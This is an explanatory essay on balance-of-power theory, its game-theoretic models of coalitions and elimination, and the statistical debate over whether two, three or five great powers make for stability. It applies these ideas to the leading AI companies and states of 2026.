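# The stability of balance-of-power systems with two, three or five actors, and what it implies for a few AI powers

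## What a balance-of-power model contains, and who the AI powers are

According to balance-of-power theory, one of the oldest ideas in the study of international relations, states keep their independence by stopping any one of them from becoming strong enough to dominate the rest. When one pulls ahead, the others build up their own forces or join together against it. Greek city-states argued about policy in roughly these terms, and the negotiators of the Treaty of Utrecht wrote the doctrine into their text in 1713. Balancing has also failed. The Chinese state of Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BC, ending a system of competing states that had lasted for centuries.

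Since the 1950s theorists have tried to say when such a balance holds and how many great powers it needs. Some answered five and others two. *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1986) used game theory and found a well-defined sense in which three is the most stable number. The question now also applies to AI, because a few companies and states lead its development and nobody knows whether their rivalry will settle into a balance of any kind.

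Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, whose 1989 book *The Balance of Power* is one of the main formal treatments, complained that scholars could not agree whether "balance of power" referred to a theory of conflict and coalitions, a description of international systems, the goals of decision makers, or a prescription for peace. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, a study that simulates such systems over the internet, quotes the complaint and then gives the narrower sense that the game theorists share, which is a relationship between the distribution of resources and the survival of every state.

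### Actors, resources and shares

An actor, or power, is a state that makes its own decisions and is strong enough to affect the balance. In some applications it can be a company. The actors live in anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority stands above them. No police force can make great powers obey a court, so each has to look after its own safety and can rely on another's promise only as far as the other has an interest in keeping it.

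Each actor holds some quantity of resources. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, treat resources as a single, infinitely divisible quantity. Every state wants as much of it as possible, and it also measures a state's ability to defeat its opponents. This quantity represents territory, population, industry and weapons together, so a state that conquers a province becomes richer and more dangerous by the same amount. Niou and Ordeshook acknowledge that this is crude and compare their world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. It is not obvious what the quantity should measure for an AI developer.

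In the models, safety depends on each actor's share of total resources. If every actor doubles its resources, nobody is safer or more exposed. In a constant-sum system the total never changes, so one actor can gain only what others lose, as when states on a fully settled continent compete for land.

Under the simplest rule of war, the side with more resources always wins, loses nothing in the fighting and takes everything the loser had. An actor that loses everything drops out of the system, which theorists call elimination. An actor with more than half of the total resources is predominant, meaning it can defeat all the others even if they unite. If nobody holds more than half, no actor is stronger than the rest combined, so defence is possible. If two actors hold exactly half each, neither can defeat the other.

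Real wars are expensive, and small states sometimes win them. Ordeshook and colleagues later added economic growth, geography and the costs of war to the theory, but the logic is easiest to see in the version without them.

A coalition is a set of actors that pool their resources, as states do in an alliance. A winning coalition holds more than half of all resources, and it is a minimal winning coalition if losing any one member would leave it with half or less. Suppose four actors have 30, 30, 30 and 10 units. Any two of the large actors form a winning coalition with 60 units. The actor with 10 units can join them, but they do not need it, which matters a good deal for its prospects.

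Polarity is the number of great powers in a system. A system with two is bipolar, as during the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union. A system with three is tripolar, and multipolar covers three or more. Alliances do not change the count, so Europe in 1914 was multipolar, with at least five great powers, even though most of them had joined one of two camps. In a bipolar system, each power must meet its rival with its own strength and whatever small allies it can find, because there is no other great power to recruit. When there are three powers, two can ally against the third.

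### Three actors with 40, 35 and 25 units

Suppose, for illustration, that actor A has 40 units, B has 35 and C has 25. No actor is predominant. Any two can destroy the third, since A and B together have 75 units, A and C have 65, and B and C have 60.

If A and B attack C, the weakest, and divide its 25 units in proportion to the strength each brought to the war, A receives about 13.3 units and B about 11.7. A then has 53.3 units and B has 46.7. B has helped eliminate its only possible ally, and A is now predominant and can destroy it.

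The result is the same whichever actor is destroyed. If A and C destroy B and divide its units in proportion to their own, A finishes with about 61.5 units and C with 38.5. If B and C destroy A, B finishes with about 58.3. Proportional sharing preserves the ratio between the two winners, so the stronger one always ends with more than half the total.

B could ask for a better bargain. To be safe after the war, B needs 50 units, which means taking 15 of C's 25. A needs the other 10 to be safe too, so this is the only division that leaves both secure. A might accept it because 50 units is more than its current 40, although B would get 60 per cent of the spoils for supplying less than half of the fighting strength. But once C has collapsed, either partner could become predominant by being the first to seize more than its agreed share. Both know this, and no court can enforce their agreement.

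So each attacker has a reason to keep the victim alive, as a possible ally against the other attacker. Wagner thought this reason was important in practice. States cannot stop their allies from taking advantage when they divide a victim, and Wagner argued that this helps preserve the victim's independence. He suggested that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be an example.

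C may still not be safe. If B refuses to join A, A may propose to C that they attack B instead, so B might join the attack on C for fear of becoming the target. Whether B does better by attacking, waiting or defending C depends on what A and C will do, and their choices depend on what they expect B to do. These choices are hard to work out by intuition, which is why game theorists took up the subject.

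### Games with and without enforceable agreements

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each player's result depends on the choices of the others. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation it may face. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. If each of two hostile states is better off armed whatever the other does, then "both arm" is a Nash equilibrium, even though both would be richer if neither did.

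Wagner warned against confusing two meanings of "equilibrium". Older writers on the balance of power use the word to mean that the international system is in balance, which a Nash equilibrium does not guarantee. If A and B each do best by attacking C, given that the other attacks, then C's destruction can be part of a Nash equilibrium, though the older writers would call it a loss of equilibrium. Much of the formal work is about whether any equilibrium of the game, in Nash's sense or a stricter one, leads to the elimination of a state.

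Game theorists also distinguish cooperative from noncooperative games. In a cooperative game, something outside the game enforces agreements, as a court does for two companies that sign a contract under the same legal system. In a noncooperative game nothing enforces them, so two states that secretly agree to partition a third will each keep the agreement only while doing so is in its interest. The names are a little misleading, since players in a noncooperative game may cooperate a great deal when each finds it worthwhile at every step.

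C's survival depends on whether A and B can make enforceable agreements. If an enforceable contract awards 10 of C's units to A and 15 to B, they lose the fear that held them back and can destroy C, leaving each with 50 units. Wagner saw this as the weakness of William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), because cooperative game theory assumes that coalition agreements are enforceable. He also concluded that, contrary to the usual hopes for treaties, a greater ability to make binding agreements may make an international system less stable.

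The main tool for cooperative games is the core, the set of divisions that no coalition can upset. A coalition can upset a division if it is strong enough to impose another that leaves all its members better off. When one actor is predominant, the core contains only the division in which that actor has everything.

With three actors, any two of which can overrule the third, the core is empty, meaning that no division of the 100 units is stable. In any division at least one actor holds something, and the other two can gain by taking it and sharing it. If A, B and C start with 40, 35 and 25, B and C can take A's 40 and split it evenly, which leaves 0, 55 and 45. A then offers C 50 each, and C accepts because 50 is more than 45. B, now with nothing, offers A 60 and keeps 40, and the bargaining can continue this way forever.

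That endless reshuffling fits a committee that divides a budget by majority vote, because a member who gets no money this year can still offer its vote to a new coalition. It fits war less well, because in balance-of-power models an actor's resources are its strength, and a state that has lost them all cannot make a counteroffer. An actor that looks ahead will therefore hesitate to join a coalition that gains it ten units now but leaves it vulnerable later. The core does not account for this hesitation, but a noncooperative model can, because it specifies the order of moves and what each actor expects to follow. Using such a model, Niou and Ordeshook showed that in at least one abstract world, a balance of power preserves the sovereignty of all states without outside enforcement.

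### Survival, a fixed division, and peace

Writers have called a system stable when all its members survive, when the division of power among them does not change, or when they do not fight. Ordeshook and colleagues call the first system stability, meaning that no state faces the loss of its sovereignty, and the second resource stability, meaning that shares of power can change only because some economies do better than others. Peace is separate from both because it concerns whether states use force, not the results of using it.

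A system can be stable in one of these three senses but not in another. Suppose A and B attack C, take 5 units each and stop, so that the division is now 45, 40 and 15. There has been a war and the division has changed, but every actor survives, so a theorist who judges stability by survival will count the system as stable so far. Suppose instead that C, under threat, gives A 10 units without fighting. Peace holds and every actor survives, but the division changes. C may also judge resistance hopeless and let B absorb it, which keeps the peace but eliminates C and makes B predominant, with 60 units.

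Stability can be measured by how few wars occur or by how many states survive, so two studies can rank the same century differently without either being wrong. In Wagner's game, some distributions of power bring both peace and survival, but states can also survive without peace. The claim that three powers are "most stable" is therefore unclear unless "stable" is defined. If weapons are dangerous enough, wars can be disastrous even when every government survives them.

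### The leading AI actors in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ranks models on an index that combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Its page for *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts that Anthropic model first with 65 points, and its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts Google's newest model third with 61, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google had taken the lead on 28 October, a day after an Anthropic model held it, and lost it again in November (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different test, put GPT-6.2 Astra first. Chinese developers are some months behind, mostly with open-weight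 models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these in late October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 12 points below the leader at the time, and according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) it matched an earlier closed American model within 93 days. Most of the leading developers are thus American or Chinese, and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes the AI world as bipolar. In *The AI Balance of Power*, he gives the United States about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of the chips that train and run AI) as of May 2025, and China 15 per cent. One can therefore count two powers (the states), three (the American companies) or five (both), though the count of five includes American computing power twice. It also assumes that the companies make their own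 decisions. Segal writes that the Communist Party clearly commands China's technology firms. In the United States, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the armed forces were still using the company's model in operations in Iran.

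## The claim of 1957 that a stable balance needs five powers

In *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), the political scientist Morton Kaplan described six types of international system and the conduct that would sustain each. He called the type closest to eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe the "balance of power" system, and he held that it needs at least five great powers. His term for these powers was "essential national actors", but "great powers" is less confusing because later theorists gave "essential" a narrower technical meaning. Kaplan's minimum is one of the best-known claims about the balance of power, and if there are only two or three AI powers, they fall below it.

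Kaplan gave the great powers in this system six rules. In paraphrase:

1. Increase your capabilities, but negotiate for them rather than fight.
2. Fight rather than miss a chance to increase them.
3. Stop fighting rather than eliminate another great power.
4. Oppose any power or coalition that is becoming predominant.
5. Constrain any power that wants to place states under a higher authority or principle.
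6. Let a defeated great power return as an acceptable partner, or help a smaller state to take its place.

The first two rules make states acquisitive and the other four hold them back. Kaplan (1961), in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics*, explained that the system can be read as a prediction, if the states' goals are taken for granted, or as advice to states that want to protect certain interests. Either way, it covers only the kind of alliance that states form, not which states will join. Alliances should be short-lived and based on the interests of the moment. Kaplan thought the changes of side at the Congress of Vienna fitted this pattern. If something persistently stops states from changing partners, he expected other features of the system to change too, possibly including the number of great powers. France's long grievance against Germany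 over Alsace-Lorraine is an obvious candidate for such an obstacle.

### Why five rather than three or four

The argument for five powers depends on how many possible partners a power has when it is attacked. If all the powers are equally strong and two attack a third, the victim has no possible partner in a system of three. In a system of four it has one. If that partner helps, the sides are equal and neither can win, but if it hesitates or demands too much, the victim is defeated. In a system of five the victim has two possible partners. Either one would make the sides equal, and with both the victim's side would outnumber the attackers. Neither partner can demand too much, because the other might accept less.

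A fifth power also makes it easier for states to change alliances. Three powers can form three two-member alliances, four can form six, and five can form ten. Once four powers have split two against two, the balance can shift only if one of them deserts its ally. With five, one power may be uncommitted, and both sides have a reason to stay on decent terms with it. The possibility of realignment also explains rule 6, since a state that may need its present enemy as an ally next year should not make it an outcast.

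A fifth power also gives the system a margin for accidents, since a great power can drop out of the balance through revolution or bankruptcy without being conquered. If a system of five loses a member, four remain, and a state attacked by two others still has one potential ally. If a system of four loses a member, the attacked state has none. By this reasoning six or seven powers would be safer still, which is why the claim sets five as a minimum.

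This assumes that only two powers attack. If three of five equal powers combine, they hold 60 per cent of the resources and the other two have nobody to recruit, which leaves the victims as badly off as one power facing two. Kaplan's rules address this case only by forbidding it. Rule 4 requires the third attacker to refuse to join, and if the war happens anyway, rule 3 requires the winners to stop before eliminating the losers.

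This creates a logical difficulty, because if every great power obeys rule 3, none is ever eliminated, whether there are three powers or five. The number matters only when some power breaks the rules, through greed or miscalculation, and the others have to contain it. So the five-power claim is best understood as a claim about how much rule-breaking a system can withstand. To establish it, one would need to know when states break the rules and what responses the others would find worthwhile.

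Kaplan called the five-power condition a "regularity" of his model and did not claim to have derived it. His other examples of regularities, in the same footnote, include that 2 is the first integer above 1 and that winter follows autumn. It isn't clear whether the five-power condition is more like the first, which is true by construction, or the second, which people learned by observation.

### Burns, Chatterjee and the odd power out

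Arthur Lee Burns of the Australian National University also favoured five powers in *From Balance to Deterrence* (1957), but for a different reason. He preferred five, or some larger odd number, of independent and roughly equal powers, because an odd number does not divide easily into two equal sides. His main interest was how new weapons alter international politics. He thought a new weapon can push the major powers into new strategies, so that they have to reassess their interests and the value of their resources, and that this matters more than the advantage it gives to the nations best at making it.

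An odd number of powers protects them only while one of them stays out. The appeal of an odd number is that it keeps the powers from all settling into two evenly matched camps, but under the simplest rule of war such camps are safe from each other, while a split of three against two is fatal for the two. Writers on the balance of power call the state that stays out the holder of the balance, and usually have Britain in mind.

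Partha Chatterjee, then at the University of Rochester, made the condition more exact in *The Classical Balance of Power Theory* (1972), using an axiomatic model in which a balance is stable when no actor or coalition is predominant. If all actors know each other's strength, the two sides must be exactly equal, and they may need to bring in neutral states to stay equal. Five equal powers can meet this condition with two on each side and one abstaining, but not once all five have chosen a side. Uncertainty makes stability harder to achieve, because a state that is unsure of its opponent's strength may want superiority as a precaution, and both sides cannot be superior. Chatterjee concluded that a multipolar system is more likely to be stable, and that the balance works best in something like the holder-of-the-balance case, but that a stable equilibrium exists only under fairly restricted conditions.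 These conclusions give some support to having several powers, but none to five in particular.

### A game for human players

Kaplan wanted a proof that rational states would choose to follow his rules, but in 1961 he reported that there was not yet a game model to derive it from. He had considered having a computer play the game. The program would have had to account in advance for every strategy and counterstrategy for every possible division of the spoils, or else play through them all, which was too complex to be practical at the time.

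He therefore turned to human players. Kaplan, Burns and Quandt (1960), in *Theoretical Analysis of the "Balance of Power"*, presented a competitive game of international politics, which they described as a device for playing out models and not as a model in itself. It was a table-stakes game, a poker term meaning that players can bet only what they already have on the table, much as a state can fight only with the resources it has. Kaplan expected players to ignore the least promising strategies from the start and to eliminate others by playing repeatedly against one another, until only strategies that held up against each other remained.

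The experimenters could change the number of players, their military strength and how fast their economies grew. They could tell some players to use deceit or follow a particular style, and they could raise the reward for risky moves or for attempts to dominate everyone else. They could therefore have compared games of three and five players under otherwise identical conditions and counted the survivors. But Kaplan wrote in 1961 that nobody had yet used the game systematically, so it had not yet produced any evidence for the number five.

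Donald Reinken later moved the work onto a computer and published a project report in a 1968 volume that Kaplan edited. Such a program needs a decision rule for each power, so its results depend on how much restraint the programmer has written into those rules. Games with human players avoid that problem but usually produce too few runs to compare. Three decades later, *Balance of Power and System Stability* reported on a seven-player game run over the internet, which was played enough times to analyze statistically how the distribution of power relates to the number of players left at the end.

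If five human players spare each other, they may have worked out that restraint is in their interest, or they may have been brought up to think that finishing off a beaten opponent is bad form. Kaplan hoped that varying the game would separate strategy from culture as far as possible. He also saw that the same doubt applies to real history. A state might have been able to make a winning bid for dominance but failed to do so because it lacked the theory to recognize the opportunity. The system would have survived, and a historian would have found a stable balance even though its members were not playing as well as they could.

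Kaplan still proposed to compare the ancient Greek, Italian and European systems, to see why some lasted and others collapsed, leaving power in fewer hands. But it was hard to decide what counted as following a rule. Britain rearmed to some extent under Baldwin in the 1930s and took some steps against Germany under Chamberlain, and Kaplan judged both efforts clearly inadequate. His theory had no criterion for deciding whether Britain was obeying rule 4 or breaking it, and he admitted that one could fudge the theory to explain almost any set of facts.

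### Riker's objection

William Riker attacked the idea that states would restrain themselves at all. His book *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) uses the theory of many-player games that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, lists Riker's assumptions. The game is zero-sum, which here means the same as constant-sum. Coalition members can pay one another for support. Players have perfect information and are rational, which for Riker meant that they want to win. According to Riker's size principle, only minimal winning coalitions form under these conditions.

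An example with five powers of 20 units each shows why. Three of them can destroy the other two and share their 40 units, which leaves each winner with about 33.3. If four of them destroy one, they share only 20 units and finish with 25 each. The coalition doesn't need a fourth member, which would take a share of the loot, so the other three would rather destroy it and share its units too.

The three winners now face the same choice. Two of them can destroy the third and finish with 50 units each. Starting with seven equal powers only makes the process longer. Four destroy three, three of those four destroy the fourth, and two of the last three destroy the third. Every such system shrinks to two equal powers if the winners share equally, and it can shrink to one if they do not. This arithmetic is an illustration, but Riker argued generally that systems of this kind are inherently unstable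 and tend to eliminate their members, whatever number they start with. Kaplan's spare partners do not prevent this, because a majority can always recruit them first.

The argument was weak as mathematics. Morgenstern advised Princeton University Press not to publish the book, saying that even its outline of game theory was full of misunderstandings. According to Damiani, Riker argued the size principle mostly in words and never tied it to von Neumann and Morgenstern's formal solution, so his attempted proof is not general. Riker also conceded that coalition builders who lack information will recruit more members than they need. He imagined 101 voters, with two loyal blocs of 48 and five independents. A bloc needs three independents to win, but it may do better to make offers to four or all five because it can't be sure who will accept. States that are unsure of each other's strength have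 a similar reason to want an oversized alliance.

Much of his evidence came from American party politics. After the War of 1812 the Federalists almost disappeared and nearly everyone belonged to the Democratic-Republicans. Andrew Jackson, who took office in 1829, then drove some members out and reduced the coalition towards a bare majority. The politicians he drove out, unlike a conquered state, could still oppose him at the next election.

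Critics have disagreed about which of Riker's assumptions is at fault. The economist Martin Shubik, who refereed the manuscript for Yale University Press and recommended it, objected to Riker's reliance on the zero-sum condition. He argued that political dealings may go on indefinitely and that the condition describes only a limited stretch of them. Wagner blamed only the assumption of enforceable agreements, not the zero-sum condition or the failure to repeat the game. But enforceable agreements could also limit the eliminations. If three powers can sign a binding contract to divide two victims, they can presumably sign another to leave each other alone. The eliminations would then stop at three powers, though the two victims would still be eliminated.

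Whether a power should join the attack also depends on what it wants. Suppose a member of the victorious three has a one in three chance of being the next victim and a two in three chance of finishing with 50 units. It would then average 33.3 units, well above the 20 it began with, so a power that cares only about its average holdings should join. A power that puts survival first might prefer to keep its 20, if refusing would not make it a target.

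Kaplan's six rules are not equally well justified if states need a reason for restraint. Rules 1 and 2 are assumptions about motive, which any such model needs. Rule 4 is partly justified because a predominant power can destroy everyone else, but each state would still prefer that others oppose it. Rule 5 is an assumption, because the arithmetic of shares does not distinguish states with a cause from other states. The case for five powers also assumes that states can change partners freely.

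Rules 3 and 6 are the difficult ones, because whether a beaten rival's value as a future ally outweighs the spoils depends on the number of powers and their relative strength. Kaplan wrote the answer into the rules without working it out. He knew that the question was open, and in 1961 he was still asking whether reason alone would force a system of "power-mad" dictatorships to adopt the rules of the balance. Niou and Ordeshook later answered Riker with their model of states that look ahead, and Wagner showed that systems of two, three or four powers can survive as well as systems of five.

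## Two great powers or several: the debate of 1964 and the statistical tests

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz answered Kaplan's case for five powers with a case for two in a 1964 article, and developed it in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), one of the most influential books in the field. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, Deutsch and Singer (1964) instead expected wars to become rarer and milder as a system moved from two powers to many. Researchers have been testing these positions against the historical record for more than fifty years, with widely conflicting results.

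Part of the difficulty is that "stability" has more than one meaning. Deutsch and Singer defined it as the probability that a system keeps its essential features, no nation comes to dominate, most members survive and no large-scale war breaks out. Almost all the statistical tests measure only war, so they provide only indirect evidence about survival.

### One rival to watch

Waltz thinks two great powers are more stable than several, partly because each has only one rival that can destroy it, so it watches that rival closely and responds quickly to any important gain. In a world of five, if Germany rearms, Britain can hope that France or Russia will deal with it, which scholars call buck-passing. John Mearsheimer also thinks two powers are safer, partly because neither has anyone to pass the buck to.

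Two dominant powers also depend less on their allies. In *Bipolarity and War*, a 1984 study of the major powers since 1815, Wayman gives two examples. In 1914 Germany's only ally among the European powers was Austria-Hungary. Germany could not risk losing that alliance, so it gave the Austrians a free hand against Serbia, and that quarrel pulled most of Europe into war. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States could make them back down because it did not need either of them for its defence.

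Waltz also thought that two powers misjudge each other less than several do. In a system of five, a government considering an attack has to estimate the strength of four other powers and guess which side each will take, whereas in a system of two it has to estimate the strength of only one, though that is still difficult.

Having only one rival may be dangerous too. Dale Copeland, another American political scientist, objected that a declining power in a bipolar system has no third power to turn to and may decide to fight while it still can. Waltz's main example, the Cold War, does not settle the matter, because he attributed the superpowers' restraint partly to their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. That capability might have restrained five powers just as well.

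### Ten pairs instead of one

Deutsch and Singer counted the pairs of powers in a system. Among n powers there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair, three form three and five form ten. When there are only two powers, every dispute has the same opponents, and each new grievance adds to the old ones. In a system of five, two powers that quarrel over one issue may need each other on another. Wayman's example is Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which fought on opposite sides in Yemen in the 1960s but were both hostile to Israel. A larger system also has more states that can mediate between two enemies.

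But each of the ten pairs in a system of five could also go to war, so adding powers makes the world more peaceful only if the risk in each pair falls fast enough to compensate. Deutsch and Singer, too, use attention to explain why that risk might fall. If each power divides its attention equally among the others, a rival gets all of it in a system of two, half in a system of three and a quarter in a system of five.

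Whether that is enough depends on how attention leads to war. Suppose the risk in each pair is proportional to the attention that one side pays the other. With three powers, there are three pairs at half the original risk, so the total risk is 1.5 times that of a two-power system. With five powers, there are ten pairs at a quarter of the original risk, and the total is 2.5 times as high. But if the risk is proportional to the product of both sides' attention, the risk in each pair falls to a quarter with three powers and a sixteenth with five. The totals are then 0.75 and 0.625 times the two-power risk, so adding powers makes the system more stable, as Deutsch and Singer argued.

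They had in mind arms races like those the British scientist Lewis Richardson described mathematically, in which each side arms in response to the other's weapons. In Richardson's equations for two states, the race runs out of control when the product of their reactions is too large, so the second assumption is plausible. But dividing attention helps much less if all five powers arm at once. Each then reacts to four rivals at a quarter of the strength, which adds up to the same reaction as to a single rival at full strength.

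Cross-cutting ties can also make things worse. A state losing on one issue may stir up another to split its opponents, and Wayman thought the Soviet Union did this when it armed militant Arab states against Israel. Deutsch and Singer acknowledged that their argument leaves out any radical change in the number or effectiveness of weapons. They also cited the historian Arnold Toynbee's figures for Italy, where the number of city-states fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 in 1527, even though a system that large had plenty of cross-cutting ties.

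### Putting a number on power

To test either argument, researchers need to know which states are great powers and how strong each one is. Schrodt (2004), reviewing Scott Bennett and Allan Stam's *The Behavioral Origins of War*, dates the statistical study of war to Richardson and Quincy Wright in the 1930s and 1940s. The field grew rapidly in the 1960s with the Correlates of War project, which Singer founded at the University of Michigan and which still supplies most of the data.

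The project's measure of strength is the Composite Index of National Capability. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, says conflict researchers use it more than any other measure. A state's score is the average of its shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A state with 10 per cent of the world's people, 15 per cent of its city dwellers, 30 per cent of its steel production, 25 per cent of its energy use, 10 per cent of its military personnel and 30 per cent of its military spending scores 20 per cent.

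The index gives a country's share of military personnel the same weight as its share of steel production, and it ignores technology, geography and the quality of government. None of its six components would help much in comparing AI developers. One advantage of the index is that anyone can calculate it for 1820 as well as for 1960.

In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey used these data to build a second index, which measures how unequally the major powers share their combined capabilities. They called it CON, for concentration. It is the standard deviation of the powers' shares divided by the largest standard deviation possible for that number of powers, and it runs from 0, when all are equal, to 1, when one power has everything. If s stands for each power's share, this comes to

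CON = √[(sum of s² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

For the three actors with 40, 35 and 25 units, the squared shares add up to 0.345. Subtracting a third leaves about 0.0117, dividing by two-thirds gives 0.0175, and the square root is about 0.13, so the system is fairly even.

CON does not measure polarity, although writers sometimes treat it as if it did. It is 0 for two equal powers and also for five. A system of five in which one power has 60 per cent and the others have 10 each scores 0.50. A system in which two powers have 44 per cent each and the other three have 4 each scores 0.49, which is almost the same, although the first system has a predominant actor and the second is about as bipolar as the Cold War.

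### Tests from 1972 to 2021

Singer, Bremer and Stuckey compared CON with the amount of war among the major powers from 1820 to 1965. They took readings about every five years and measured war in nation-months, so two states fighting for a year count as 24. An even distribution of capabilities was associated with less war in the nineteenth century and more in the twentieth. The first result supports the balance-of-power school, and the second supports its opponents, who think that a clear superiority keeps the peace.

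Waltz thought uncertainty made governments blunder into war, while Deutsch and Singer thought it made them careful. In *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War* (1978), Bueno de Mesquita saw no reason to assume, as both sides did, that all leaders respond to uncertainty in the same way. He also argued that uncertainty comes more from changes in a system's structure than from the structure itself. He described polarity by the number of poles, how tightly the members of each bloc hold together, and how separate the blocs are. He found no support for the older hypotheses in about a century and a half of data, but in the twentieth century increases in tightness were closely linked to the outbreak and length of wars. In 1992, Paul Huth, Scott Bennett and Christopher Gelpi took up his point about leaders in a study of disputes among great powers, and argued that the effect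 of uncertainty depends on how willing leaders are to take risks.

Wayman suspected that the two sides of the 1964 debate were partly arguing about different things, because a system can be bipolar in its distribution of power or in its alliances. During the Second World War, power was spread among several states, but nearly all of them had joined one of two camps. By the early 1970s, two states had most of the power in Europe, but the camps had begun to loosen. Wayman measured both kinds of bipolarity for the major powers at five-year intervals from 1815 to 1965 and found almost no correlation between them (0.01).

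Wayman classed power as bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of all major-power capabilities. Wars were about as frequent under bipolarity as under multipolarity. But three-quarters of the wars that began under multipolarity were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those that began under bipolarity were small, which favours Waltz. In the twentieth century, an increase in the number of separate alliance blocs was followed by less war, which favours Deutsch and Singer, but in the nineteenth it was followed by more. Wayman suggested that rising tension in the nineteenth century led both to war and to looser alliances, because governments left their alliances to keep their options open.

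His threshold is awkward for studying three powers because it counts every tripolar system as bipolar, even one with three equal powers. The two strongest of three always hold at least two-thirds of the total. Five equal powers count as multipolar, because any two of them hold only 40 per cent.

Data from a longer period seemed to support Waltz. Thompson (1986), in *Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare*, compared warfare between global powers in unipolar, bipolar and multipolar years from 1494 to 1983. War was least likely when one power was much stronger than the rest, slightly more likely with two leading powers, and much more likely with several. But when Thompson divided the record into shorter periods, bipolarity was sometimes as dangerous as multipolarity. *A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict*, a University of Alabama thesis, tested several scholars'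 definitions of polarity with the same research design and also found unipolar systems the most peaceful and multipolar systems the least.

Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, studied a change in polarity that happened long before nuclear weapons existed. Europe was multipolar from 1495 to 1521 and bipolar from 1521 to 1559, when the Habsburgs and the Ottomans were its two great powers. Hopf found about the same level of instability in both periods, although Waltz's theory implies that the second should have been calmer. He explained this by the balance between attack and defence, which includes military technology, leaders' beliefs about strategy, and how far a conqueror can turn captured resources into further strength. The simplest rule of war assumes that conquerors can use everything they capture, so on Hopf's account it describes an unusually dangerous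 world. Manus Midlarsky replied in *Polarity and International Stability* (Midlarsky and Hopf) that the effect of polarity depends on how scarce resources are. This would explain why the change from several powers to two made so little difference in the sixteenth century.

Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that wars are most frequent at middling levels of concentration and rarer when capabilities are either very even or very uneven. A researcher who fitted a straight line only to the cases from low to middling concentration would conclude that concentration causes war, and one who used only the cases from middling to high would conclude that it prevents war. This may not explain the split between the two centuries, because Wayman reports that concentration was lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War, so the twentieth century's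 largest wars came after some of its most even distributions. Mansfield counted how often wars began, not how large they became, so his finding and Wayman's may concern different things. Mansfield also separated the number of major powers from the inequality among them, which is not possible with CON alone.

By the 2000s researchers had largely stopped testing polarity by itself. Bennett and Stam's 2004 book compared many explanations of war on the same data, including the structure of the system. A 2019 study by Daniel Geller and Konstantinos Travlos, which Travlos (2020) summarized in a blog post, *Publication Summary*, covered 1816 to 2007. It combined the distribution of power with a scale for how far the major powers manage their affairs together. A year gains a point if nearly all the major powers belong to common security institutions or congresses, and another if nearly all belong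 to an alliance aimed at none of them. It loses a point and a half if some of them are allied against another. The early years after the Congress of Vienna score highest, and the Cold War years from 1950 to 1970 score lowest. Geller and Travlos concluded that a more peaceful world needs both concentrated power and cooperation among the major powers.

This is probably the most informative test of the past decade, because it allows the effect of the distribution of power to depend on how the powers use it. But the superpowers did not fight each other even in the years that scored worst on it, so cooperation of this kind cannot be necessary for peace between two great powers. Nilsson (2021), in *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, studied a narrower question, how long wars lasted between 1816 and 1992. He tried five measures of polarity and found some support for the view that wars last longer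 when there are more poles. However, a system with longer wars could still have fewer of them.

### Few wars and movable definitions

The great powers have fought too few wars for statistical tests to work well. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, puts the average over the past five centuries at one great-power war per decade, but counts only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since 1945. Researchers can enlarge the sample by including every war between states, and *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports 38 since 1946. But most of those wars involved small states, and the number of great powers may have had little effect on them.

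There are even fewer systems to compare than wars. As Hopf complained, Waltz's evidence was limited to the multipolar systems before the two world wars and the bipolar system after them. The Cold War is a single case, however many years of data it supplies. Nuclear weapons were also present almost from its start, so comparing the years before and after 1945 can't separate the effect of having two powers from the effect of the bomb. The peace may not even need a special explanation. Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* describes a researcher's model in which the risk of war has not changed since 1823. Long periods of peace appeared fairly often in the alternative histories it generated, because large wars are so rare.

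There is hardly any modern evidence on systems with only two or three major powers. The Correlates of War list that Geller and Travlos used includes at least four major powers at all times from 1816 to 2007, and the Cold War counts as bipolar only because two of them were so much stronger than the others. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* studies tripolar systems through much older cases, including China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD.

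Researchers also disagree about what a pole is. Bueno de Mesquita found that, in the twentieth century, more pairs of poles went with more war over the next five years, which seems to contradict Wayman's result about alliances. But Bueno de Mesquita counted blocs among all states, while Wayman counted only the major powers. In 1960 one of Bueno de Mesquita's eleven blocs consisted of Finland and Mongolia. Adding it to the other ten raises the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would. The 1950s were the most bipolar decade since the Napoleonic Wars by Wayman's measure of alliances but one of the four most multipolar by Bueno de Mesquita's, so it is not surprising that their correlations differ.

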